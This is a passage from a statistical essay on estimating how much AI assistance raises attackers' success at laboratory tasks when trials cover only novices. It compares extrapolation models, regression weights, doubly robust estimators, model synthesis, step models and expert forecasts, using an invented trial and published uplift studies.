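We can use the trial data to rule out values of *L* that are too small, but not to confirm that a value is large enough. In the invented trial, partial skill raises uplift from 2 points to 5 among people of ordinary persistence, so the smallest limit consistent with the results is 3 points per step. The true limit could be higher, because uplift might change fastest at the empty cell.

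The choice of 3 also excludes the possibility that many people would worry about most, which is that skill and persistence reinforce each other. If *d* is 7, partial skill adds 3 points for highly persistent people, the same as for everyone else, so reinforcement would require a larger *d*. That is quite possible, because someone may need a certain level of skill before AI advice is usable at all, and enough persistence to keep acting on it until it works. Gains could then be small for people with only one of these traits and large for people with both.

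The analyst should therefore report results for several limits. For any *L* of at least 3, *d* lies between 5 − *L* and 4 + *L*. A limit of 5 gives an average uplift of 2.8 to 4.6 points, and a limit of 10 gives 1.8 to 5.6. The upper end reaches the company's threshold of 5 points when *L* is 7, so the company's decision depends on whether one trait could change uplift by 7 points in people who already have the other.

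The size of a step matters as much as the limit. "Partial skill" might mean a month of practice or two years, and a limit that is reasonable for the first could be far too tight for the second. The analyst can also set separate limits for skill and persistence. If a step in skill changes uplift by at most 3 points and a step in persistence by at most 2 (again the smallest limits the results allow), *d* lies between 3 and 7.

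*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to questions such as what would happen if everyone's pesticide exposure fell by a fifth. Koo and colleagues keep the original question because changing it to suit the data "moves the goalposts". When they reanalyzed data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, methods that assumed full coverage suggested protective associations. Those associations no longer held once they allowed for modest variation in outcomes outside the well-covered region.

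Koo and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both place the limit on average outcomes, which in an uplift trial would mean the success rates with and without AI. This gives a much wider interval than a limit on uplift, because it allows the rate without AI to be at its lowest while the rate with AI is at its highest. In the invented trial, the largest change per step is 6 points without AI and 9 points with it. With those limits, the success rate in the empty cell lies between 4% and 14% without AI and between 6% and 21% with it. Then *d* could be anything from −8 to 17 points, and the average uplift anything from 1.2 to 6.2. An analyst who limits uplift directly assumes that the two rates move together, which the covered profiles suggest but do not prove for the empty cell.

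Sampling error in real trials makes it harder to detect a limit that is too small. Khan and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a yeast data set for which they knew the right answer. With a limit of 2, 99.5% of samples with 5,000 observations were compatible with the assumption, but only 10.6% of samples with 10,000 were. Uplift trials have far fewer participants. Huang adds that a trial of very similar people can look robust because effects vary little among them, even though it leaves out much of the variation in the target population. A trial of novices may therefore suggest a small *L* because it excluded everyone with skill.

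Sampling error affects the ends of the interval too. If the success rates came only from the 200 invented volunteers, each end of the range from 3.2 to 4.2 points would have a standard error of about 5 points. An analyst who reported that range without a confidence interval would greatly overstate its precision.

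## What statistical models predict for absent profiles

An analyst who wants one value of *d* instead of a range can fit a statistical model to the volunteers' results and use it to predict how people with both partial skill and high persistence would do. The model takes skill and persistence as inputs, so it returns a number for any combination of the two, including one that no volunteer has. In the invented trial, ordinary models give values of *d* from 4 to 10 points, and all of them fit the volunteers' results exactly or almost exactly.

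### Five predictions from one trial

The simplest model adds the effects of persistence and skill. Without AI, high persistence raises the success rate of unskilled people by 4 points, from 4% to 8%. Partial skill raises the rate of people with ordinary persistence by 6 points, from 4% to 10%. The model therefore predicts that people with both traits succeed 4 + 4 + 6 = 14% of the time without AI and 6 + 6 + 9 = 21% of the time with it, so *d* is 7 points.

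An analyst could equally well describe the same results by saying that high persistence doubles the success rate and partial skill multiplies it by 2.5. People with both traits then succeed 20% of the time without AI (4% × 2 × 2.5) and 30% with it (6% × 2 × 2.5), so *d* is 10.

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies the odds of success rather than the success rate. Fitted separately to the people with and without AI, with no interaction between skill and persistence, it predicts success rates of 18.8% without AI and 27.4% with it, so *d* is 8.6 points.

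A decision tree instead divides the volunteers into groups and predicts each group's average. If it divides them by skill first, attackers with both traits go into the partially skilled group. The tree cannot divide that group by persistence, because every volunteer in it has ordinary persistence, so it predicts their rates of 10% and 15%, and *d* is 5. A tree that divides by persistence first predicts the rates of the highly persistent volunteers without skill, and *d* is 4. A nearest-neighbor method predicts from the most similar volunteers, who are in the same two groups because each group differs from these attackers in one trait. A random forest averages many trees, so its *d* is between 4 and 5.

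| Model | Success without AI | Success with AI | *d* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the highly persistent volunteers | 8% | 12% | 4 |
| Copy the partially skilled volunteers | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Add the effects | 14% | 21% | 7 |
| Logistic regression, no interaction | 18.8% | 27.4% | 8.6 |
| Multiply the effects | 20% | 30% | 10 |

### Why the trial cannot choose between them

The analyst has three success rates in each arm of the trial. The adding, logistic and multiplying models each have three unknowns: a starting level, an effect of skill and an effect of persistence. All three models therefore reproduce the observed rates exactly.

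They are versions of one equation. Let *p*₀₀ be the success rate of people with neither trait, *p*₁₀ the rate with skill only, *p*₀₁ the rate with persistence only, and *p*₁₁ the rate with both. Then

g(*p*₁₁) = g(*p*₁₀) + g(*p*₀₁) − g(*p*₀₀) + *γ*,

where g is the scale on which the analyst combines effects and *γ* is the interaction between skill and persistence. Only people with both traits are affected by *γ*, so the trial contains no information about it. Setting *γ* to zero gives 14% without AI if g is the success rate itself, 18.8% if g is the logarithm of the odds, and 20% if g is the logarithm of the rate. "No interaction" is thus a different assumption on each scale, and at most one of the three can be true here. Adding an interaction term to the model does not help either. Many programs drop a term they cannot estimate and then predict as if it were zero.

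Analysts more often fit a single logistic regression to everyone, with one AI effect for all profiles. In the invented trial, this model's fitted rates differ from the observed rates by no more than 0.1 percentage points, which no real trial could detect. The model gives a *d* of 7.8.

Recruiting more people with the same three profiles would not show which model is right. With 200 volunteers, the additive estimate of 7 points would have a standard error of about 15 points, so sampling error would obscure the 3-point difference between the models. With 20,000 volunteers, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 4.1 to 9.9. If the effects actually multiply, that interval would be precise but would exclude the true value of 10.

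Analysts often choose a model by cross-validation, hiding some results and checking how well each model predicts them. Hong and colleagues compared four models of their laboratory trial this way. The two that allowed participants to differ in skill scored −309.0 and −310.8, and the two that did not scored −362.7 and −364.9 (higher is better). This is a good reason to include differences in skill among the volunteers. But cross-validation tests predictions only for the kinds of people who took part. In the invented trial, every hidden result would come from one of the three covered cells, where the adding, logistic and multiplying models make identical predictions, so their scores would tie.

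To choose one model over another, the analyst needs a theory of how skill and persistence lead to success. For example, if the task has two stages, and partial skill multiplies the chance of passing the first by 2.5 while high persistence doubles the chance of passing the second, then it is correct to multiply the two effects.

Adding is correct under a different theory, in which each trait helps different people. Imagine 100 people with neither trait who work without AI. Four succeed, four others fail only because they give up too early, and six others fail only because they lack skill. If all 100 had both traits, 14 would succeed. But the four who give up too early may be among the six whom skill would help, because either trait would be enough for them. In that case only 10 would succeed, as in the tree that copies the partially skilled volunteers.

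Some people may also need both traits, with neither helping alone. If there are many of them, the success rate could be far above 20%. The range from 4 to 10 points covers only the predictions of five convenient models, so *d* could lie outside it.

### A simulated trial with a known answer

In a simulation the true effect is known, so a reader can check which model comes closest. *Implications of Interactions in Treatment Comparisons* fits three logistic models to a simulated trial of people aged 50 or over, in the version where the treatment's effect changes steadily with age. At age 30, the true odds ratio is 0.67. Based on the published coefficients, the model that ignores the interaction with age predicts 0.25, the model with a straight-line interaction predicts 0.41, and the model that allows a curved interaction predicts 0.51.

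The model without an interaction has the narrowest confidence interval, about 0.20 to 0.30, but that interval excludes the true value. A confidence interval measures how precisely the trial estimates the quantities in the formula, assuming the formula is right, so it does not account for the chance that the formula is wrong at age 30.

The most flexible model came closest in that example but did worst in another, where the essay's trial includes some younger people, for a total of 3,556 participants. There, the straight-line interaction extrapolates fairly well, while the flexible one does badly for the very young. At age 20, the true odds ratio is 0.90, but the straight-line model implies about 1.3 and the flexible model about 3.1. Choosing a more flexible model therefore doesn't make extrapolation safe.

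### The weights inside a regression

Earlier, weighting failed for the empty cell because there was no volunteer to weight. Linear regression still produces an estimate from the same volunteers. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, 2021) proves that a linear regression estimate is also a weighted combination of the participants' outcomes, and gives formulas for the weights. The weights sum to one within each arm, but unlike ordinary weights they can be negative.

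In the additive model, the predicted rate for people with both traits is the rate for persistence only, plus the rate for skill only, minus the rate for neither:

8% + 10% − 4% = 14%.

The three covered cells in each arm of the invented trial contain 60 people with neither trait, 20 highly persistent people and 20 partially skilled people. Each highly persistent or partially skilled volunteer gets a weight of 1/20, and each volunteer with neither trait gets −1/60.

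Because of the negative weights, the model oddly predicts less success for skilled and persistent attackers when volunteers with neither trait do better. If 5% of those volunteers had succeeded without AI instead of 4%, and nothing else had changed, the prediction for skilled and persistent attackers would fall from 14% to 13%.

Arbour and colleagues, following Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, summarize an estimate's reliance on negative weights as its negative influence:

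negative influence = (sum of the sizes of the negative weights) / (sum of the sizes of all the weights).

Here the three covered cells have total weights of 1, 1 and −1, so the negative influence is 1/3.

These weights depend on the covariates and on who received AI, but not on anyone's success. Trial organizers could calculate them once they know who has enrolled and which attackers they want to study, before any result can affect their choice of model. The calculation can also identify individuals with surprising weights. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta examine a well-known study of a job training program, with 185 participants and 2,490 nonparticipants. One common regression gave a large negative weight to a nonparticipant who had earned more than $150,000 in 1975.

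The weights also show that the additive model leaves out the combination of skill and persistence. In the invented trial, the weighted average of each trait is exactly 1, so the weighted volunteers match the attackers in the empty cell on each trait separately. But the weighted share of volunteers with both traits is 0%, while among these attackers it is 100%. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta warn that features outside the model can remain badly unbalanced in this way, and that the estimate can then be highly biased if those features affect the outcome.

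A prediction can be unreliable even when its negative influence is zero. Trees and random forests use no negative weights, so they cannot predict a success rate above the highest observed group average. If a tree uses the partially skilled volunteers' success rate as its prediction for the attackers, it matches the attackers on skill but not on persistence. The prediction is right only if persistence makes no difference to people who already have some skill, which is at least as strong an assumption as that the effects of skill and persistence add. In simulations by Arbour and colleagues with a target outside the range of the data, unrestricted linear extrapolation was the most accurate method when the true relationship was linear. When the relationship was curved, a small amount of extrapolation still helped, but a large amount caused large errors.

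The measure can also miss extrapolation when the analyst computes it for the whole attacker population. The additive model's average for all attackers gives the three covered cells weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. None is negative, because predicting the empty cell puts a negative weight on people with neither trait, but their own share of the population adds a larger positive weight. The negative influence is therefore zero, although the model still extrapolates for a fifth of the attackers. It makes sense to calculate the measure separately for each empty profile.

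The measure does not apply directly to logistic and multiplicative models, because their predictions are not weighted averages of outcomes. These models also add two terms and subtract a third, but the terms are log odds in logistic models and log rates in multiplicative ones.

### Bayesian models and the prior

A Bayesian analyst can start with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that are plausible before seeing the data, and update it with the trial's results, rather than setting the interaction to exactly zero. This seems better suited to an empty cell because the resulting interval includes uncertainty about the interaction. But the trial has no information about the interaction, so its results cannot update that part of the prior.

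Suppose the analyst takes the additive prediction of 7 points and allows *d* to differ from it by an unknown amount, with a prior centered on zero. For simplicity, suppose also that the measured uplifts are exact. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for *d* runs from about 5 to 9. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it runs from about −3 to 17. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. *Implications of Interactions in Treatment Comparisons* notes that a skeptical prior on the interaction would narrow the wide intervals of its flexible model outside the trial's age range. That is reasonable if the analyst has grounds for the skepticism, but a reader could easily mistake the narrower interval for stronger evidence.

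A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that spares the analyst the choice between adding and multiplying. The analyst instead specifies how strongly the uplifts of different profiles are correlated, with less correlation between profiles that are less alike. Let *m* be the prior mean for the uplift of every profile and *s* the prior standard deviation. Let *ρ* be the correlation between profiles one step apart, and *ρ*² the correlation between profiles two steps apart. If the measured uplifts of 2, 4 and 5 points are exact, then

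predicted *d* = *m* + *ρ*(4 − *m*) + *ρ*(5 − *m*) − *ρ*²(2 − *m*),

with a standard deviation of *s*(1 − *ρ*²).

When *ρ* is close to 1, the prediction is almost the additive one of 7 points, including its negative weight, and the interval is very narrow. When *ρ* is close to 0, the volunteers' results no longer affect the prediction, which is *m*. The table shows the results for a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 5 points.

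| Correlation per step (*ρ*) | Predicted *d* (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | −3 to 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −9 to 11 |

A Gaussian process's intervals widen away from the data, but only up to a limit set by the prior, which here is about 10 points on either side of the prediction. Doubling *s* would double the width of every interval in the table. The trial provides little evidence for choosing *s* and *ρ*, because both describe how uplift varies across profiles and the trial has measured only three.

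For attackers who are very different from the volunteers, the model's prediction depends almost entirely on the prior. If *ρ* is 0.5, the correlation with a profile five steps away is about 0.03. Many analysts set the prior mean to the average in their data, which is 3.0 points for the invented volunteers. The model would then predict an uplift of about 3 points for an attacker with ten years of practice, because that is the average among the volunteers, most of whom have none.

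### What "unobserved participants" means

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task is a prediction for "unobserved participants and tasks". It comes from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the participants as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much skill varies within that group.

A model of this kind makes a prediction for a new person by drawing a skill level from the distribution it estimated from the volunteers. The credible interval therefore accounts only for ordinary differences between novices. Hong and colleagues say its upper limit likely rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold on a typical task, which is a reasonable conclusion for people like their participants but not for more skilled attackers.

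An analyst could estimate uplift for skilled attackers by entering a very high skill level into the model, but the model's formula would largely determine the resulting risk ratio. If the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 at every skill level, someone who succeeds 5% of the time without AI would succeed 7.3% of the time with it, a risk ratio of 1.46. Someone who succeeds 80% of the time without AI would succeed 85.7% of the time with it, a ratio of only 1.07. The lower ratio follows from the assumption of a constant odds ratio, so it is not evidence that skilled people benefit less from AI in relative terms.

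### Why doubly robust estimators lose their protection

Doubly robust estimators combine an outcome model with weighting based on a model of who takes part in the trial. With a large enough sample, the estimate is correct if either model is correct. But if no volunteer has a given profile, weighting cannot help, and the estimate for that profile depends on the outcome model alone.

The most common version, augmented inverse probability weighting, starts with the outcome model's predictions for all the attackers. It then compares the model's predictions for the volunteers with their actual results, and uses the weighted errors as a correction. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of attackers with profile *x*, *m*(*x*) the uplift the model predicts for that profile, and *u*(*x*) the uplift the trial measured. With correct weights, the estimate is

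Σ *q*(*x*) *m*(*x*) over all profiles + Σ *q*(*x*) {*u*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)} over covered profiles.

The model's prediction cancels for every covered profile, leaving only the measured uplift. The prediction for an uncovered profile stays uncorrected, because no volunteer's result can show the model's error. In the invented trial, the estimate is 2.8 + 0.2 × (the model's prediction of *d*).

Suppose the outcome model is badly wrong and predicts an uplift of 3 points for everybody. The correction fully fixes the predictions for the three covered profiles, so they contribute the correct total of 2.8 points. In the empty cell, *d* stays at 3 points. If the analyst rescales the weights to sum to one, the correction grows and the estimate implies a *d* of 3.5, the same value as rescaling with weights alone. Neither version provides any information about people with both traits.

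Even with a correct model of who takes part, the estimate for the empty cell depends entirely on the outcome model. Doubly robust estimates can also extrapolate through negative weights. Arbour and colleagues point out that the combined weights can be negative even if neither the weighting nor the outcome model uses negative weights by itself.

Tai and Lin, in *Comparing the Performance of Estimators for Transporting Trial Treatment Effects*, a conference abstract for ISPOR Europe 2026, tested this problem in a simulation. ISPOR is a professional society for health economics, a field in which analysts often have to apply a trial to patients it excluded. Tai and Lin compared seven estimators:

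- the unadjusted trial result;
- weighting, with weights rescaled to sum to one;
- g-computation, which averages an outcome model's predictions over the target population;
- augmented inverse probability weighting, in a standard and a rescaled version;
- targeted maximum likelihood estimation, another doubly robust method, also in two versions.

One simulation study tested three degrees of overlap between the trial and the target population: moderate overlap, a near violation of positivity and a structural gap. In each setting, the outcome continued into the poorly covered region either in a straight line or along a curve. The study fitted the outcome and participation models with Super Learner, which combines the predictions of several algorithms.

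When the outcome was linear, g-computation and the doubly robust estimators had minimal bias in all three settings (moderate overlap, a near violation of overlap, and a structural gap) and did better than weighting. With a curved outcome, every adjusted estimator did well under moderate overlap, but all seven estimators were substantially biased under a near violation or a structural gap. Rescaling the weights in the doubly robust estimators made the results slightly less variable but did not reduce the bias. The unadjusted estimate was the most biased throughout, so adjusting for the measured covariates still helped.

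The abstract does not report how large the biases were, and their size would depend on how sharply the simulated outcome curved. The pattern matches the formula above. The good results with a structural gap came from outcome models that happened to extrapolate in the right direction, since there were no volunteers in the gap to correct them. Super Learner could not prevent the failures because it chooses how to combine its algorithms by checking their predictions against people in the data. An analyst with a real trial also does not know whether the outcome is linear in the region without volunteers.

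Tai and Lin conclude that their results support alternatives such as combining a statistical model of the trial with a mathematical model. The mathematical model can include outside information about the kinds of people missing from the trial.

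## Filling the gap with outside evidence

Zivich and colleagues developed the kind of combination that Tai and Lin recommend, and call it model synthesis.

### How model synthesis works

Zivich and colleagues explain the method using a testing clinic where most patients were women, but the trial data came from 1,016 people who were all men. The trial compared two text messages, one offering a home test kit and the other a walk-in test, and recorded who got tested within six weeks.

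The analyst starts by fitting a logistic regression to the men, then adds a term for women:

log odds of getting tested = *α*₀ + *α*₁*a* + *α*₂*v* + *w*(*β*₀ + *β*₁*a*).

Here *a* is 1 for the home kit and 0 for the walk-in test, *v* is age, and *w* is 1 for women and 0 for men. The men's results determine the three *α* values. *β*₀ is the difference between women and men of the same age who are offered a walk-in test, and *β*₁ is how much the effect of the home kit differs for women. Neither can be estimated from the men's results, so both must come from other sources, such as other trials, observational studies or a panel of experts.

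Because nobody knows the *β* values exactly, the analyst gives each a probability distribution. A computer draws one set of *α* values that reflects the trial's sampling error, one set of *β* values from the outside distributions, and a new random sample of the clinic's patients. It calculates the average effect and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both *α* and *β*.

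In the invented trial, the analyst can put a distribution directly on *d*. Suppose outside evidence suggests a mean of 9 points with a standard deviation of 4. The estimated average uplift is then 2.8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.6 points, and uncertainty about *d* contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. With 200 volunteers, this has little effect on the total uncertainty, because sampling error in the three covered profiles contributes about 3.7 points. With 20,000 volunteers, sampling error falls to about 0.4 points, and *d* becomes the main source of uncertainty.

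### Testing the method on the clinic

The original trial included women, so Zivich and colleagues could compare each method with an analysis of the full data. Among men, 53% of those offered a home kit got tested, compared with 21% of those offered a walk-in test, a benefit of 32 points. The full data showed a smaller benefit for women. If we apply the estimated differences between men and women to the men's rates and ignore age, the rates for women are about 39% and 23%, a benefit of 16 points.

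Narrowing the population to men overstated the benefit for the whole clinic by about as much as dropping gender did. Synthesis with accurate *β* values nearly reproduced the full-data estimate, with a wider interval. A vague distribution gave a much wider interval, though the estimate still favored home kits. That distribution was centered on zero and allowed the odds to shift up to about sevenfold in either direction. When Zivich and colleagues reversed the signs of the accurate values, synthesis overstated the benefit.

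The accurate values came from the full data, including the women. The test therefore shows that the method gives a correct answer when the outside information is correct, but not that an analyst could find such information.

Zivich and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations of a similar clinic, where the true benefit was 21.7 points. This time the accurate values came from a separate simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women.

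| How the analysis handles women | Average error (points) | Average interval width (points) | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the population to men | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Drops gender | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Vague outside term | +7.8 | 43.0 | 100% |
| Accurate outside term | −0.2 | 16.8 | 98% |
| Outside term with the wrong sign | +20.5 | 16.3 | 0% |

The wrong-sign term caused about twice as much error as leaving women out did. Its interval was about as narrow as the accurate term's, so a reader could not tell from the widths which term was wrong.

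### Leaving a group out as a zero term

Zivich and colleagues object to dropping a covariate and to narrowing the population because each fixes the covariate's contribution at exactly zero. If the analyst sets both *β* values to zero with certainty, synthesis gives nearly the same results as either method.

This objection applies when somebody uses a result for men to describe the whole clinic. It is too strong for an analyst who reports that result and makes no claim about women. In the invented trial, the two shortcuts fix *d* at 3.5 points (narrowing) and 5 points (dropping persistence). An analyst who finds either value plausible can center a distribution on it to allow for some uncertainty. At the other extreme, if the outside model predicts that all or none of the missing people succeed, synthesis reproduces the worst-case bounds.

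### Extending the method to laboratory skill

Gender has two values in this example, whereas laboratory practice can run from no weeks to many years. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, adapt the method to such covariates. If a trial covers people with up to *v*₀ weeks of practice, one version of their model is

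uplift(*v*) = *γ*₀ + *γ*₁*v* + *δ* × max(*v* − *v*₀, 0).

The trial determines the two *γ* values, and *δ* is the change in slope beyond the trial's limit. Ordinary extrapolation sets *δ* to zero, which assumes the line continues unchanged. The analyst can add more changes in slope, for example to let uplift rise during the first year of practice and fall later, as Chan and colleagues expect.

The simulations concern an HIV treatment and a trial limited to people with a CD4 count (a measure of one type of immune cell in the blood) of 300 or less. When the line continued above 300, extrapolation was off by only 1%. When the benefit leveled off above 300 and declined above 800, extrapolation overestimated the average effect by 22%, and only 7% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Synthesis with accurate outside slopes was off by about 1%. Using a vague distribution centered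 on zero did not correct the estimate, which was still 23% too high, but the intervals were 2.6 times as wide as extrapolation's and 95% of them contained the true value.

Zivich and colleagues also applied the method to a real trial of two HIV drugs versus one. The 276 women in the trial had baseline counts from 124 to 771, while the 1,932 women in the target group had counts from 0 to 1,972. The trial's range covered 71% of the target group, 20% were below it and 9% above. From drug studies of the period, the analysts judged that the second drug would change the later CD4 count by between −20 and 150 in the low group and between −20 and 100 in the high group. The estimated effect in the covered group was an increase of 78, so the average for everyone lies between

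0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × (−20) + 0.09 × (−20) ≈ 50

and

0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94.

Allowing for sampling error widened the range to 23–120. Extrapolation gave an estimate of 51, with a confidence interval from −47 to 150, so it could not rule out harm. Synthesis could rule it out, but only because the analysts had reason to think the second drug would not do much harm in the groups the trial missed.

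The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a harder case because its volunteers had at most two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. Even if an analyst estimated the slope of uplift over those two weeks with a standard error of only 1 point per week, extrapolating to an attacker with a year of practice would give a standard error of about 50 points. It makes more sense to use an outside estimate beyond the trial's range, as in the HIV analysis, than to extend the line.

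### Trials with skilled participants

A randomized trial of people the first trial excluded would give the most direct evidence about them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account of the laboratory trial by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, mentions PhD students as possible participants in an extension. Such a trial could estimate uplift for partially skilled or expert people of ordinary persistence. But it would leave the last cell of the invented trial empty unless some of the skilled volunteers were also highly persistent, and it would have no participants with harmful intent.

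Skilled people are also harder to compare than novices. A researcher with three years of practice and a laboratory head with twenty might both count as experts, and in a small trial, most of the veterans could end up in one group by chance. Organizers could reduce this problem by matching participants on experience before randomly assigning them to groups.

OpenAI's 2024 study tested experts on written tasks. To apply its results to laboratory work, an analyst would need another term, estimated from outside evidence, for how well written performance carries over to the lab. That term would also need a probability distribution.

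Zhang's computer-based study offers indirect evidence about people who are good at using AI. Language models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests the novices did not get all the help the models could give. A more adept user might score closer to the models alone, so the models' scores could inform the outside term for such people on computer-based tasks.

They are a weaker guide to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). But people can use AI heavily without using it well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

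### Studies of AI assistance to trained researchers

Hong and colleagues contrast their results with demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work. Many of these demonstrations don't fill the gap for experts because they measure something other than uplift.

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory carried them out. The cost of producing a test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data analysis tools, but the team also improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so the result does not isolate the AI's contribution. People chose the goal and set the limits of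 the experiments.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also reports that the protein yield rose by 27%. Cost and yield don't measure a person's chance of completing a task, and the project had no comparison group of similar researchers working without AI. The project is evidence that AI can contribute to laboratory work when experts use it, so an analyst would be wrong to set the outside term for well-equipped experts or organized groups to zero just because novices gained little. But it doesn't show how large that term should be, and it provides little evidence about a partially skilled person working alone without robots.

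### Models of the task's steps

An analyst can also break a task into steps, estimate how AI and skill affect each one, and combine the estimates. This helps when there are studies of the separate steps but none of a skilled person doing the whole task.

Active Site explains that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. In cell culture, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it, compared with 16% and 18% in molecular cloning and 18% and 12% in the last core task. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt the last task, so its rates already include that step. If success at cloning were independent of success at the other two tasks, 2.9% of participants would have finished all three with AI (0.16 × 0.18) and 2.2% without it (0.18 × 0.12).

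The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. With so few successes, chance may explain part of the discrepancy, but people who did well at one task were probably more likely to do well at the others. A step model therefore needs to multiply the probabilities of passing each step among people who passed the earlier ones, rather than the averages for all participants.

A step model can also produce a value of *d*. Suppose the invented task has a planning stage and a hands-on stage, and people with neither trait pass each stage 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 4%. AI raises the planning pass rate to 30% and the overall rate to 6%. Partial skill raises the hands-on pass rate to 50%, so the overall rate is 10% without AI and 15% with it. These four overall rates match those in the invented trial.

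High persistence doubles the unskilled rates to 8% and 12%. If it does this by allowing more attempts at the hands-on stage, the pass rate for that stage rises from 20% to 40%, which takes about 2.3 independent attempts. With the same number of attempts, a partially skilled person would pass the stage about 80% of the time (1 − 0.5^2.3). People with both traits would then succeed overall 16% of the time without AI and 24% with it, so *d* is 8 points. If persistence instead doubles the chance of passing the planning stage, *d* is 10 points.

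So the choice between 8 and 10 depends on where persistence helps, which researchers can study in volunteers who lack one of the traits. Records of how often people retried each stage would be useful evidence, but a regression on final success rates alone cannot use them.

Step models can also include steps that trials leave out, such as setting up a laboratory. If lone attackers manage this one time in ten, with or without AI, an uplift of 5 percentage points among people who already have a laboratory becomes half a point for lone attackers. An insider can skip that step. Step models are therefore useful for partially skilled people, lone actors and insiders, although trials have not measured several of the required probabilities for any of these groups. Modelers must also guess how harmful intent changes behavior at each step.

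### Expert judgment

Expert judgment is the only source that can provide an estimate for every attacker profile, including an organized group or a skilled person with harmful intent. Those estimates are useful only if they are reasonably accurate.

The laboratory trial offers a way to check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before learning the results, the respondents predicted how many novices in each group would finish the three core tasks. The table shows their median predictions and the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The last two columns are calculated from the two rates in each row.

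| Source | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Every row of predictions is too high for both groups. The biosecurity experts' medians, which fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, were also too high. Averaging more experts' opinions would not have removed this shared error. The virologists, who know the most about such work, overestimated success rates the most, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups of respondents were not statistically significant.

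The high forecasts were understandable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the tasks still proved much harder for novices than they expected.

The trial contradicts the forecasts less if they are read as ratios. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to 6 points, which excludes the median respondents' 15 points. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their 2.25. The virologists' ratio of 1.33 is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by combining data from all five. So the respondents may have misjudged how hard the work is more than how much AI multiplies the chance of success. But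 an analyst who takes only a ratio from experts still needs the attackers' success rate without AI.

Agreement among experts is a poor guide to how uncertain an analyst should be. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, then made new predictions. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, their median forecast for the AI group was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts was between 6% and 7.5%. This agreement was to be expected, because the respondents had all just seen the same number. An analyst who used this spread as the width of an outside distribution would be assuming that newer models could make little difference.

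Parry and colleagues also asked for something close to a transport estimate. Respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to accompany roughly a doubling of the overall risk. The question covered accidents as well as attacks and did not separate types of attacker, so the answer cannot fill any particular cell.

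Experts might judge trained people more accurately than they judge novices, because they work with trained people every day, but there is no laboratory trial of trained people to check this against. Analysts can still make the question easier by starting from the observed results. They could ask experts how someone with a year of practice would have done in the same laboratory, rather than asking for a success rate from scratch, and request a low and a high estimate before a best one.

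The outside distribution should still be wide. If a panel's best estimate of *d* is 10 points, the estimated average uplift is 4.8 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points for *d*, the 95% interval for the average runs from 4.0 to 5.6, ignoring sampling error. The median forecasts for the novice trial missed the observed uplift by about 16 points, and using that as the standard deviation widens the interval to −1.5 to 11.1. A single miss cannot establish the right width, but an analyst who chose 2 points would be claiming to know far more about untested people than the forecasters knew about the volunteers.

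## How far extrapolation alone moves an uplift estimate

However an analyst fills the empty cell, the average uplift in the invented trial is 2.8 + 0.2*d*. The 2.8 points come from the trial's data, and the 0.2*d* comes from extrapolation.

### Totals under different models

The first five rows of the table use the predictions of ordinary models, while the last row is a scenario that none of those models allows for.

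| How the analyst fills the empty cell | *d* (points) | Average uplift (points) | Share of the total from the empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the highly persistent volunteers | 4 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Copy the partially skilled volunteers | 5 | 3.8 | 26% |
| Add the effects | 7 | 4.2 | 33% |
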